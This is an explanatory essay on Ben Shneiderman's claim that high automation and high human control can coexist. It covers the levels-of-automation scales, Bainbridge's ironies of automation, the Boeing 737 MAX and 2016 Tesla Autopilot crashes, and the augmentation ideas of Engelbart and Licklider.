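# Human-Centered AI and the Claim That High Automation and High Human Control Can Coexist

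## Why more automation was long taken to mean less human control

Human-centered AI is an approach to designing artificial intelligence that starts from the people who use a system and what they should be able to do with it. The version discussed here comes from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), whose *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* argues that a designer can aim for high automation and high human control in the same product. For some forty years, engineers and psychologists had usually drawn the two as opposite ends of one line, and Shneiderman admits that one of his own textbooks did too.

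Cruise control in a car helps distinguish automation, human control and autonomy. The driver brings the car up to speed and presses a button, and a controller then works the throttle. This is *automation*, a machine doing all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. *Human control* is a person's ability to set what a system does, see what it is doing, and change or stop it. The driver has this control through the button, the speedometer and the brake pedal. *Autonomy* is a system's choosing and carrying out actions without a person's approval. A car that chose its own speed and road would have a good deal of autonomy. Cruise control has very little, because the driver chooses both and the controller only adjusts the fuel, adding more on a hill without approval.

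Many writers use automation and autonomy as synonyms. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) separate two senses of autonomy: self-sufficiency, which is doing a job without outside help, and self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. A Roomba that vacuums a room unaided is self-sufficient. The Mars rover, which NASA engineers controlled tightly, had little self-directedness. Cruise control is self-sufficient at one small job but hardly self-directed. On the older view, these distinctions mattered less than the general trend that a person has less say in a task as a machine takes over more of it.

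### The ten levels

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what "men are better at" (improvising, exercising judgment) and what "machines are better at" (quick response, smooth and precise force). Engineers working from such a list would tend to assign each function entirely to the person or to the machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) departed from this approach in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which dealt with underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. They thought engineers could not yet build a robot that did the whole job alone, so they suggested two ways to get part of the benefit: supervisory control, in which a person assigns tasks to a machine and then monitors it, and a scale with degrees of automation between none and full.

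The original table ran to three pages. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, used a much shorter version, and that is the one most later writers copy. In paraphrase:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lays out all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few |
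| 4 | Proposes one |
| 5 | Carries out its proposal once the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to refuse, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

At level 1, a driver crossing a city compares routes on a map, picks one and drives it. At level 5, a navigation program suggests a route and starts guidance only if she accepts it. At level 10, the car chooses a route and drives it without asking for her approval or telling her which one it chose.

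The levels in between show what the person gives up, and in what order. At levels 2 to 4, the program finds the options and shows her fewer of them at each level. At level 5 it carries out its plan only if she approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless she objects. From level 7 on, she can no longer prevent the choice, and the higher levels only reduce what she is told about it. Because each step moves something from her to the computer, more automation on this scale means less human control by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

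### Four stages, and six levels for cars

Parasuraman and colleagues made the scale more flexible by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can have different levels of automation at different stages. For example, a phone on a dashboard collects traffic reports and estimates journey times with no help from the driver, suggests a route she may decline, and leaves the steering to her. A single number for the whole system would not show these differences. The four-stage model also lets a designer keep a person in charge of some stages, for instance by automating the first two heavily and the decision lightly.

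Within any one stage, though, the old scale still runs from human control to machine control. Shneiderman takes the underlying message to be that full automation is the goal. That reading fits poorly with the three authors' proposed tests for a design, which first assessed its effects on the operator's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. A design that automated everything and kept an inattentive, out-of-practice operator in reserve would do badly on them.

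The Society of Automotive Engineers, a standards body, rates driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car handles one function, such as steering or speed, so cruise control belongs here. Level 2 lets the driver take hands off the wheel and foot off the pedal at the same time. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over on request. A level 4 car doesn't need the driver to take over within set areas and weather conditions, and a level 5 car can go wherever a human driver could. The names of the levels, from "no automation" through "conditional" to "full", describe the car but not the driver.

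The SAE levels rank cars by how much of the driving they do, whereas Sheridan and Verplank ranked systems by who handles which part of a single decision. Both scales put the person at one end and the machine at the other. Level 3 is awkward because the driver has nothing to do but must be ready to take over all of the driving. In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, Sheridan (2018) worked out the best design for the take-over request and concluded that the definition of level 3 is incomplete and that at least one important level is missing.

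### Losing skill and losing track

The trade-off described so far comes from how people drew their scales. It persuaded practitioners because operators in control rooms and cockpits could keep all their formal powers over a machine but lose the ability to use them. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which is mainly about industrial plants that run under automatic control while an operator waits for abnormal conditions. The designer of such a plant may regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is then left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, along with monitoring the automated ones.

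Her account begins with the loss of manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting in a few actions, and the output changes smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only been watching may have become a beginner again, and he discovers this when the plant is already in trouble. He may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. An emergency calls for an operator who is more skilled and less busy than usual, but the one who takes over is less skilled and busier.

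Knowledge also fades without use, and people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must respond quickly to an alarm has no time for that and acts on very little information.

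Bainbridge pointed to studies of vigilance, going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, and somebody then has to notice when they fail. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it weighs more factors than he can, and faster. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, and it is unclear what he should judge them by if the owners installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

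The final irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training, because their operators get no practice during normal work.

For this paper, Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and on observation rather than running an experiment. At one plant, managers had to be present through the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Some of the studies she cites point the other way. In one, pilots said they planned further ahead in an aircraft emergency with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them from flying. She also did not think the loss of human control was inevitable. Operators could have a short spell of hands-on control in each shift, which reduces automation a little and restores some control, as the one-line view would predict.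 But she also recommended two measures that require no reduction in automation: simulator practice, and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is too late to correct.

The complaint was common by then. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) said that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

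Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, later named this problem the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators' situation awareness (their grasp of what is going on and what is likely to come next) drops, and they become less likely to be able to take over when needed. Bainbridge had noticed that operators stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. In Endsley's account, this is the central problem, because improving the machine makes its human backup worse. A driver whose cruise control cuts out every ten minutes stays alert, but one whose cruise control cuts out once in ten years probably does not.

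In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley attributes operators' loss of awareness partly to poor monitoring and trust in the machine, and partly to changes in the feedback they receive, some intended by designers and some not. She attributes the rest to reduced engagement, since people process information differently when they take it in passively than when they act on it. Her earlier paper with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), explored the idea that intermediate levels of automation might keep operators involved enough to stay aware. This approach aimed to preserve human control by stopping short of full automation.

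In *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Endsley says the conundrum will undermine performance and safety in many applications for as long as success depends on human oversight and intervention. It does not apply to a machine that needs no human backup. An engineer could therefore read the conundrum as a reason to stop at partial automation or as a reason to pursue full automation.

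### A description or a goal

Sheridan has rejected the idea that the levels were advice to designers. In 2000 he remarked that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected". Canellas and Haga (2020) cite a 2018 comment in which he said that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation", and that the US road-safety agency's categories for automated vehicles show levels applied where they do not fit. In his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he says the levels were originally meant to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

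The 1978 report supports him to a fair extent. Johnson and colleagues point out that the table's full title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers extended it to whole activities by teams of people and machines. The report also allowed for arrangements that a ladder leaves out. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) credit the report with the distinction between trading control, where the person and the machine take turns at a task, and sharing it, where both work on the task at once.

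Readers who took the levels as guidance still had some reason to. Sheridan's 2000 paper with Parasuraman and Wickens offers its model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. In a 2012 passage that Shneiderman quotes, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the levels "unproductive" as the scientific grounding for a development roadmap. This criticism implies that some people had been using them that way.

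The levels also have problems as a description. Johnson and colleagues doubt that they form an order. A level 3 navigation program shows the driver three routes and lets her choose. But if it has left out a fourth that she would have preferred and had no other way to learn of, the program has arguably decided more than she has. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and they are frustrated by the gap between the models' predictions and what is observed.

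Reprints of the short list often add "low" beside level 1 and "high" beside level 10. These labels make a set of options for dividing up one decision look like a ranking, with the computer deciding everything at the top. The higher levels then seem like goals, though nothing in the list establishes that designers should aim for more automation.

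## Shneiderman's two-dimensional framework

Shneiderman replaced the single line with a two-axis chart. Computer automation increases from left to right, and human control increases from bottom to top. A designer can choose any point on the chart, including the upper right corner, where both are high.

Shneiderman had changed his own wording some years earlier. The first edition of his textbook *Designing the User Interface* (1986) referred to "balancing" automation and human control, but the sixth edition (2016) replaced "balancing" with "ensuring" human control. He described this change in *Human-Centered AI*, his slides for a National Academy of Sciences workshop (Shneiderman, 2021). The slides also quote a Google design guidebook that still described "an essential balance between automation and user control", though it allowed that automation and augmentation can work together.

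In the 2020 paper, Shneiderman claims that high automation and high human control can go together if the design is good, and he supports this with products that people already use. He also makes two stronger claims, that designs combining the two are more likely to be reliable, safe and trustworthy, and that they will greatly increase what people can do. He argues for these two claims but reports no experiments testing them.

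### The four quadrants

The lower left quadrant, with little automation and little human control, contains simple devices such as clocks, mousetraps and land mines. A land mine does one thing, and the soldier who buried it cannot control who sets it off.

Shneiderman reserves the upper-left quadrant, with high human control and low automation, for activities that people want to master themselves, such as playing the piano, riding a bicycle, baking or playing with children. A pianist may use a computer for training or to review a performance, but having a machine play the piece for her would defeat the purpose.

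Shneiderman leaves some tasks to the machine alone, in the lower right of his framework, because they happen too fast for a person to control or are predictable enough to automate. An airbag has to open before the driver could decide anything, and the same goes for anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and defensive weapons. Engineers understand gear changes, or skids on a normal highway, well enough for the car to handle them. Since nobody can step in when a very fast system goes wrong, he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring in use. A design that proves itself in this way can count as reliable, safe and trustworthy with little human supervision.

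The upper right is for complex, poorly understood tasks that involve creative decisions in varying conditions. Shneiderman places these tasks at the frontier of research, but his examples in that part of the chart are the camera and the elevator, which are mature products.

Shneiderman says the goal is "often, but not always" to be in the upper right, where human control and automation are both high. Tasks can also move within the framework, because a machine can take over more of a task as the conditions around it become standard. He gives the elevator shaft as an example of a standard condition. He thus uses the elevator as an example of both a product with high human control and a task regular enough to hand to a computer. These are compatible because the passenger still chooses the floor while the machine handles the shaft.

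The consequences of a mistake also matter. A bad film recommendation does little harm, although Shneiderman warns that people can manipulate recommender systems to sway elections or spread hatred. Errors in medicine, law or finance do more harm, but a doctor may have time to think over an algorithm's advice or consult a colleague. After a stock market crash set off by trading algorithms, managers with good logs can often repair the damage. Shneiderman finds life-critical systems such as cars and aircraft the most challenging, because there may be no time to deliberate and no way to undo the harm.

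Two strips along the edges of the chart mark danger. The strip at the far right represents excessive automation, and the strip at the top represents excessive human control, where a person is free to make a deadly mistake.

### Pain relief in all four quadrants

Shneiderman's most detailed example is patient-controlled analgesia, in which patients recovering from surgery or with severe cancer squeeze a trigger to give themselves pain medication. He sketches a device for each quadrant.

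A morphine drip bag has low automation and low human control because it delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals, regardless of the patient's condition or wishes.

A device with more automation but still little human control chooses the doses itself. It can vary them by time of day, the patient's activity and readings from sensors on her body. Shneiderman points out that these sensors do not measure the pain she feels.

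In the design with high control and low automation, the patient squeezes the trigger to determine the dose, the frequency and the total. She could overdose, so the device needs an interlock, a mechanism that blocks a dangerous action. It typically locks the trigger for 6 to 10 minutes after each dose and limits the total over 1 to 4 hours. A patient who squeezes constantly gets at most six doses an hour with a 10-minute lockout and ten with a 6-minute lockout. The limit on the total can reduce this further. If a hospital set a 6-minute lockout and a limit of eight doses an hour, she would get her eighth dose after 42 minutes and no more until the hour was up.

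In the upper right, the patient still squeezes the trigger when she wants relief, but sensors and machine learning set a suitable dose based on data about her and her illness, and the device prevents overdosing. She can get an explanation of how the device works and why limits matter. A hospital control center monitors hundreds of these devices, deals with power cuts and other failures, reviews the records and collects data for the next model.

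The design sensibly has the patient report how much it hurts, which the machine cannot sense, while the machine handles a calculation that she is in no position to make. But it is a proposal, and Shneiderman offers no trial of it. The patient may also have less control than she had with the plain trigger, because the machine now chooses the size of the dose. The design rates high in human control mainly if the explanations and the control center staff count too. Shneiderman does count them, so "human control" on his chart can be shared by several people, some of whom may be far from the bedside.

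### The camera and the elevator

The phone camera and the elevator are his everyday examples of high automation with high control. The decisions divide as follows.

| | The user decides | The machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Phone camera | Where to point it, how far to zoom and when to shoot; portrait, panorama or video; flash on, off or automatic; filters, cropping, brightness and contrast afterwards | Aperture, focus and color balance; how to correct for shaking hands and difficult light; whether to flash, if the user leaves it on automatic |
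| Elevator | Up or down, and which floor | How to coordinate several cars and where to position them for the time of day; when the doors open and close; how to stop the car from falling if a cable breaks |

The camera is the stronger example. The screen shows the picture before the user takes it and updates as she moves. If the automatic focus settles on a bush instead of the friend standing behind it, she can touch the friend's face to correct it. Without the automation, she would have more settings to adjust, but most people would be less likely to get the picture they wanted. In this sense the automation adds to her control over the result. A bad photograph also matters little, because she can take another.

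It is less clear that control is high with the elevator. A passenger chooses a direction and a floor, but not the speed or which car comes. She can see where the elevator is, and firefighters and furniture movers have override controls. Shneiderman remarks that users of mature devices "think of themselves as operating" them, but a person can feel in control of something that gives her few choices. One could reasonably put the elevator lower on the chart.

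Elevators and cameras are also easy cases, because a passenger can express everything they want in two button presses and a camera user can judge the result at a glance. Shneiderman most wants to combine high automation with high human control in complex, poorly understood tasks, which lack these advantages. The camera shows that the combination is possible, but not how often designers can achieve it.

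### The design principles

Shneiderman calls his rules for building such products the Prometheus Principles, after the figure in Greek myth who gave fire to humanity. They are:

- **Consistent interfaces**, so that users can form an intention, express it and revise it.
- **Visible objects and actions**: whatever the user is working on stays on display, as the camera's preview does.
- **Quick, small, reversible actions**, so that a mistake is cheap to undo.
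- **Feedback** on every action. The elevator button lights up when a passenger presses it.
- **Progress indicators**, such as the display showing which floor the elevator has reached.
- **Completion reports**: a tone sounds on arrival and the doors open.

A simple thermostat follows most of them. It shows the room temperature next to the setting, so a resident can see what to change. She turns it up, hears the heating come on, and later sees the reading rise. The thermostat then keeps the room at the set temperature on its own. Home appliances work similarly. Someone can stop a dishwasher to add a plate, or switch an oven from baking to broiling to brown a chicken.

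These principles make a system understandable, predictable and controllable, which Shneiderman thinks builds users' confidence in their own abilities. He acknowledges that applying them usually involves trade-offs and that designers need to test the results carefully. Some tasks also lack the conditions the principles depend on, such as time to read feedback or an easy way to undo an action. A dose of morphine is hard to reverse, so the pain device needs a lockout as well as a clear display.

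### Reliable, safe and trustworthy

Shneiderman labels the goal in the upper right "Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy" and gives each word a specific meaning, tied to the people responsible for it.

*Reliable* systems come from sound engineering. Engineers run widely accepted benchmark tests, keep checking data for quality and bias as conditions change, and keep audit trails that let investigators reconstruct failures, as an aircraft's flight recorder does. *Safe* systems come from management that builds a culture of safety, in which leaders commit to safety, staff can report problems, internal boards review failures and near misses, and the organization publishes reports on its failures. *Trustworthy* systems have independent oversight from bodies such as government regulators, standards organizations, auditors, insurers that pay out for failures, and certifiers like Underwriters Laboratories.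 Shneiderman prefers "trustworthy" to "trusted" because people sometimes trust systems that do not deserve it.

These meanings describe the organizations around a product more than the product itself, and they don't depend on its place on the chart. A pacemaker gives the patient almost no control, yet its manufacturer can keep good records, run a careful company and answer to a regulator. Shneiderman accepts this when he allows proven designs in the lower right to earn the label. He expects more from high-control designs because people who answer for mistakes push designers to add audit trails and clear feedback, and retraining and redesign then follow quickly. This is plausible, but a well-run company can still sell a dangerous machine, so a buyer would also want to know the accident rate.

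His companion article of 2020, on what he called three fresh ideas, assigned these duties to software teams, managers and industry-wide certifiers. His 2022 book, also titled *Human-Centered AI*, added government regulation, according to *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman*, a review by Killoran and Park (2024) in a business ethics journal. They praise the book's practical detail but doubt the usefulness of its scale for measuring trustworthiness, which relies on subjective items such as whether "fairness was tested". They worry that companies could use the scale as superficial cover, and would prefer incentives for companies to test AI systems before releasing them.

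### The Boeing 737 MAX

Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. It acted on readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, because a plane stalls when that angle is too steep. Shneiderman says the designers believed the system could not fail, so they left it out of the user manual and did not train pilots to override it. He also mentions that it depended on a single sensor.

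Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) published the official account, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). According to Bellamy (2019), the investigators blamed a combination of a misaligned sensor, failures in pilot reporting and training, poor oversight of certification, and flaws in the design of MCAS. Reliance on one sensor was among the nine contributing factors they listed (Cranfield University, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). Investigator Nurcahyo Utomo said that the factors were connected and that the accident might not have happened if any one of them had been absent (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019).

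The evidence on the designers' beliefs counts against Shneiderman's version. While the investigations were under way, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, issued recommendations in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The assessments of MCAS had considered unintended activation and assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond in a particular way. NTSB found that the crews faced several alarms and alerts at once and did not respond as assumed. The safety case therefore allowed for failure but relied on the pilots to deal with it, which is close to the problem Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

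Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's final report named a single probable cause, repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, the NTSB objected that the crew's handling of the event should also count as a cause. The Ethiopian report left out the NTSB's objections, so NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. The NTSB also thought that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the sensor, and said that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all MAX operators four months before the crash, which would have been around November 2018, soon after the Lion Air accident. Shneiderman's point that the manual left out MCAS therefore fits the Lion Air crash better than the Ethiopian one, although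 sending information to an airline does not ensure that its pilots are ready to use it.

The official findings support Shneiderman on the main design fault, which was that MCAS overrode the pilots based on a single sensor. "Excessive automation" is a slightly misleading name for this, since MCAS did only one narrow job and modern airliners automate much more without trouble. The remedies that follow from his description are a second sensor, a full entry in the manual and training in the override. These would move the aircraft up the chart, towards more human control, and make the automation more reliable without reducing it.

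### The 2016 Tesla crash

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, as the truck turned left across the highway. The car was traveling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. It went under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the driver died. He was using Autopilot, which adjusts the car's speed to traffic and steers within a lane. Autopilot is level 2 on the SAE scale, which means the driver must watch the road at all times.

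Shneiderman says the NTSB's report cited excessive automation, and he quotes its warning about automation introduced "because we can". Those words come from a concurring statement by board member Christopher Hart, which chairman Robert Sumwalt joined, not from the Board's findings. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB identified the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention because he relied too much on the automation. The Board added that Autopilot's design contributed, since it allowed him to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

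The NTSB's figures show how far the Tesla driver had disengaged. Given the car's speed and the line of sight, each driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other and react, but the car's records show no braking or steering by the Tesla driver. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the system detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Above 45 mph, Tesla's software waited between one and five minutes before first warning a driver whose hands were off the wheel. The investigators also judged steering-wheel pressure a poor sign of attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

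Killoran and Park describe the accident as a head-on collision in which a self-driving car failed to tell a white vehicle from the sky. The NTSB instead explained that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that it did not identify this one. The US road-safety regulator tested the car on a track and concluded that the crash-avoidance system had no defect. None of the manufacturers it contacted said that their emergency braking was meant for crossing traffic.

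Hart's full statement supports Shneiderman's view more than the quotation alone suggests, but also complicates it. Hart argued that the aviation industry had learned from experience to move towards "human-centric" automation, which aims to improve the performance of the person and the machine together. He thought ordinary drivers might take the name "Autopilot" to mean that they could stop paying attention, a criticism Shneiderman repeats. But Hart also expected automation to save tens of thousands of lives a year by eventually replacing the driver. He objected to a design that required drivers to pay attention but did too little to ensure that they did.

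### Too much human control

The Williston crash also belongs in the other danger strip, excessive human control. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the driver could switch it on elsewhere, including on roads with cross traffic. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, which would take that choice away from the driver. After the crash, Tesla shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel and made Autopilot shut off for the rest of a trip after three warnings.

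Shneiderman's own examples of preventing excessive control work the same way. An ignition lock with a breath test stops a drunk driver from starting the car. Positive Train Control keeps train engineers from taking curves too fast. Pilots can engage reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear shows the plane is on the ground. A self-cleaning oven stays locked above 600°F. He concedes that a badly designed lock can be annoying, such as one that locks car doors too often.

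Each of these locks adds automation and removes a power from the user, which is the trade-off that the one-dimensional view predicts. Shneiderman can accept this because he wants high human control, not the maximum. But it is hard to say where "high" ends and "excessive" begins, because he gives no measure of either axis. He calls developing one an important research task.

On a version of the chart for cars, Shneiderman puts the cars of 1980 at modest automation and high control, and the self-driving cars of 2020 at high automation and inadequate control. He hopes that the cars of 2040 will reach the upper right. In the text, though, he expects safer cars to eventually need less control from the driver, while regional centers modeled on air traffic control manage thousands of vehicles, track near misses and adjust speeds for the weather. As with the pain device, part of the human control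 moves from the user to a supervisor elsewhere, so a commuter and a traffic manager might disagree about whether such a car is high in human control.

### Four types of control

In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, Shneiderman (2022) divides the vertical axis into four types of control, which he presents as a starting point that designers can add to.

Shneiderman asks designers to think about *degree of control* instead of levels of automation. His example is a programmable thermostat, which is automated and gives its owner better control over the temperature. He recommends setting the degree separately for each part of a complex task, and illustrates this with five parts of driving. The driver mostly chooses the route, with suggestions from the car. Parking can be highly automated, and so can staying in a lane in some circumstances. The driver selects a speed and cruise control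 holds it. The driver needs full control when meeting an emergency vehicle, because they may have to follow a police officer's hand signals. The list resembles the four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, but it divides driving by subtask instead of by stage.

With *shared control*, the person and the computer handle different features at the same time. The camera works this way, and so does a navigation program, where the user enters the start, destination, means of transport and departure time. The algorithm offers routes based on traffic, and the user picks one because it is short, scenic or avoids a certain road. The old ten-level list can describe this last step, since offering a few options is level 3, but it leaves out the user's earlier choices about where to go and when.

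*Time frames of control* separate immediate decisions from longer-term ones. A thermostat switches the heating on and off minute by minute, while its owner sets the temperature for the hour or the day, adjusts it for visitors and vacations, and changes from heating to cooling in the summer. NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles and point their antennas and solar panels on their own, while controllers on Earth choose the destinations, deal with equipment failures and pursue unexpected opportunities. Aircraft have at least four time frames. Automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, ground controllers and airline managers change speeds and flight plans by the hour, and managers plan maintenance by the week.

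This type best explains how high automation and high human control can coexist. The homeowner and the thermostat make different decisions. The thermostat alone decides whether to run the heating at any given minute, so on the older scale the machine has all the control and the owner has none. But that scale covered only a single step, whereas Shneiderman considers the whole activity. Over a winter, an owner who lets the thermostat handle the small decisions has more control over how warm the house is.

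Long-term control is useful only if short-term decisions cannot do irreversible damage before anyone reviews them. The owner of a cold room has hours to notice and turn up the heating. But the MCAS software brought down an aircraft within minutes, so weekly maintenance reviews could not have helped the passengers already on board. Shneiderman also calls for overrides, such as those firefighters use in elevators, and says drivers may need them in bad weather or emergencies.

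*Evolution of control* is how people's use of a device changes as engineers improve it. Early automatic transmissions performed poorly, but over several decades engineers made them smoother and more efficient than most drivers changing gear by hand, and buyers came to accept them. Drivers can still take over on a steep hill or an icy road. Shneiderman includes in this process both training people to use more automation and changing designs for the conditions that still need a person.

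Shneiderman leaves some trade-offs unsettled. He asks whether cars should refuse to go more than 20 mph over the speed limit, which would save many lives but would also stop a parent rushing an injured child to the hospital. In 2020 he also listed fading skill and attention among the difficult questions that remained. In 2022 he suggested that AI could help with these by alerting drivers, equipment operators and medical staff and giving them immediate feedback on their performance. The Tesla in the Williston crash already had escalating alerts, and the NTSB concluded that they were not an effective way to keep the driver engaged.

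## Supertools and the older idea of augmenting people

Shneiderman proposes that designers aiming for the upper right of his chart build *supertools*, highly automated products that the user still directs and is responsible for. The word is recent, but it belongs to the older tradition of *augmentation*, which means using computers to extend what people can do instead of replacing them. Two Americans wrote the classic statements of that idea around 1960, and they pictured the computer's relationship to its user differently.

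### Engelbart's architect

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the research institute SRI, wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) as a report for the US Air Force. He set out to increase people's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He wanted a way of working that combined hunches and trial and error with powerful concepts and electronic aids, rather than "isolated clever tricks" for particular situations.

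Engelbart illustrated this in 1962 with a scene that he noted was still fiction. An architect sits at a screen three feet on a side and works with a computer called the "clerk". He enters a reference line, and an excavation appears on the picture of the hillside. He specifies a six-inch floor slab and walls eight feet high, shifts the whole structure about five feet, and checks how it looks from the road. The computer calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the roadway between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. It also combines the daily routines of everyone who will use the building to show where congestion might occur. The computer does a great deal of work, and the architect makes every decision about the building, so this example would fall in the upper right of Shneiderman's chart.

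The theoretical part of Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* explains why he expected so much from such a machine. He argued that people tackle complex problems using artifacts (physical objects, from pencils to computers), language (the concepts and symbols they think with), methodology (their procedures and strategies), and training in all of these, rather than mental ability alone. He called this combination the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained, and he wanted engineers to improve it as a whole.

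His reason was that a change in one part spreads to the others. He imagined a typewriter with a reading stylus that could copy any line of an earlier draft into a new one. A writer with this machine could put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later. Because revising took less effort, she could also keep more elaborate files and follow more complicated lines of argument, so a machine that only copied text would change how she thought through a problem.

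Engelbart also ran a small experiment in making a tool worse, by fastening a pencil to a brick. Writing with it was slower and less precise, and anyone who hurried had to write larger. He suggested that if people had never had a better writing tool, record keeping, commerce and government would have developed differently. The experiment shows only that a clumsy tool makes writing harder, but his conjecture about its wider effects is reasonable.

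### Licklider's colleague

Two years earlier, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had opened *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree. Licklider hoped that people and computers would soon work together as closely. He wanted to think with a computer as one does "with a colleague whose competence supplements your own".

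Part of his case came from a 1957 study of his own working day. About 85 percent of the time he counted as thinking went into getting ready to think, such as finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's data to a common measure. In one case he spent several hours calculating to make six sets of results comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He admitted that a sample of one person was inadequate. He also noticed that he had been choosing problems by how much clerical work they involved, and a computer that did this work would let him choose them for better reasons.

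Licklider distinguished his idea from two others. In the older systems, which he called "mechanically extended man", the operator supplied all the initiative and the machine only extended his arm or eye. In newer control systems, the operators mostly did what engineers could not feasibly automate. Bainbridge made the same observation about industrial plants 23 years later. Licklider considered the newer systems failed attempts at full automation rather than partnerships.

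Licklider also saw that people and computers took different kinds of instructions. A programmer had to specify every step, whereas someone sending a colleague from Boston to Los Angeles just names the destination. He described two ways to let computers accept goals too. Engineers could write programs that devised their own procedures for reaching a stated goal, or they could give the user a stock of ready-made routines to call up by name and combine. Today's AI agents, programs that take many steps towards a task without approval of each one, follow the first approach, while Shneiderman's supertools are closer to the second.

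### Why Shneiderman is closer to Engelbart

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the present choice between AI teammates and supertools to these two works, with the teammate descending from Licklider and the supertool from Engelbart. The link to Licklider needs some qualification, because Tong calls the partnership co-equal and Licklider did not. Licklider left the goals, criteria and evaluations to people, and he expected the computer to have "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in judging relevance. Most of this division of labor also fits Shneiderman's supertools.

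Licklider and Shneiderman differ more over how long the arrangement will last. Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. After that, he was willing to concede that machines would do most of the thinking.

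Shneiderman makes no such concession. His 2021 essay on human-centered AI rejects the idea that autonomous machines can meaningfully exceed or replace human intelligence, creativity and responsibility. He sees human control as a permanent aim and thinks a computer should never be modeled on a colleague. Engelbart's computer fits this view better because it remains a tool for a person trying to understand something. Engelbart's theory classes the computer as an artifact, like the pencil, although the nickname "clerk" suggests an employee.

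Engelbart and Shneiderman also agree that users don't need to see all of a computer's inner workings. Engelbart wrote that users need not care how a computer stores information, provided it can display the information in a form that matches how they think about it. Shneiderman gives the example of a car ignition, where turning the key sets off complex calculations in the engine computer, but the driver only needs to know that the car will start.

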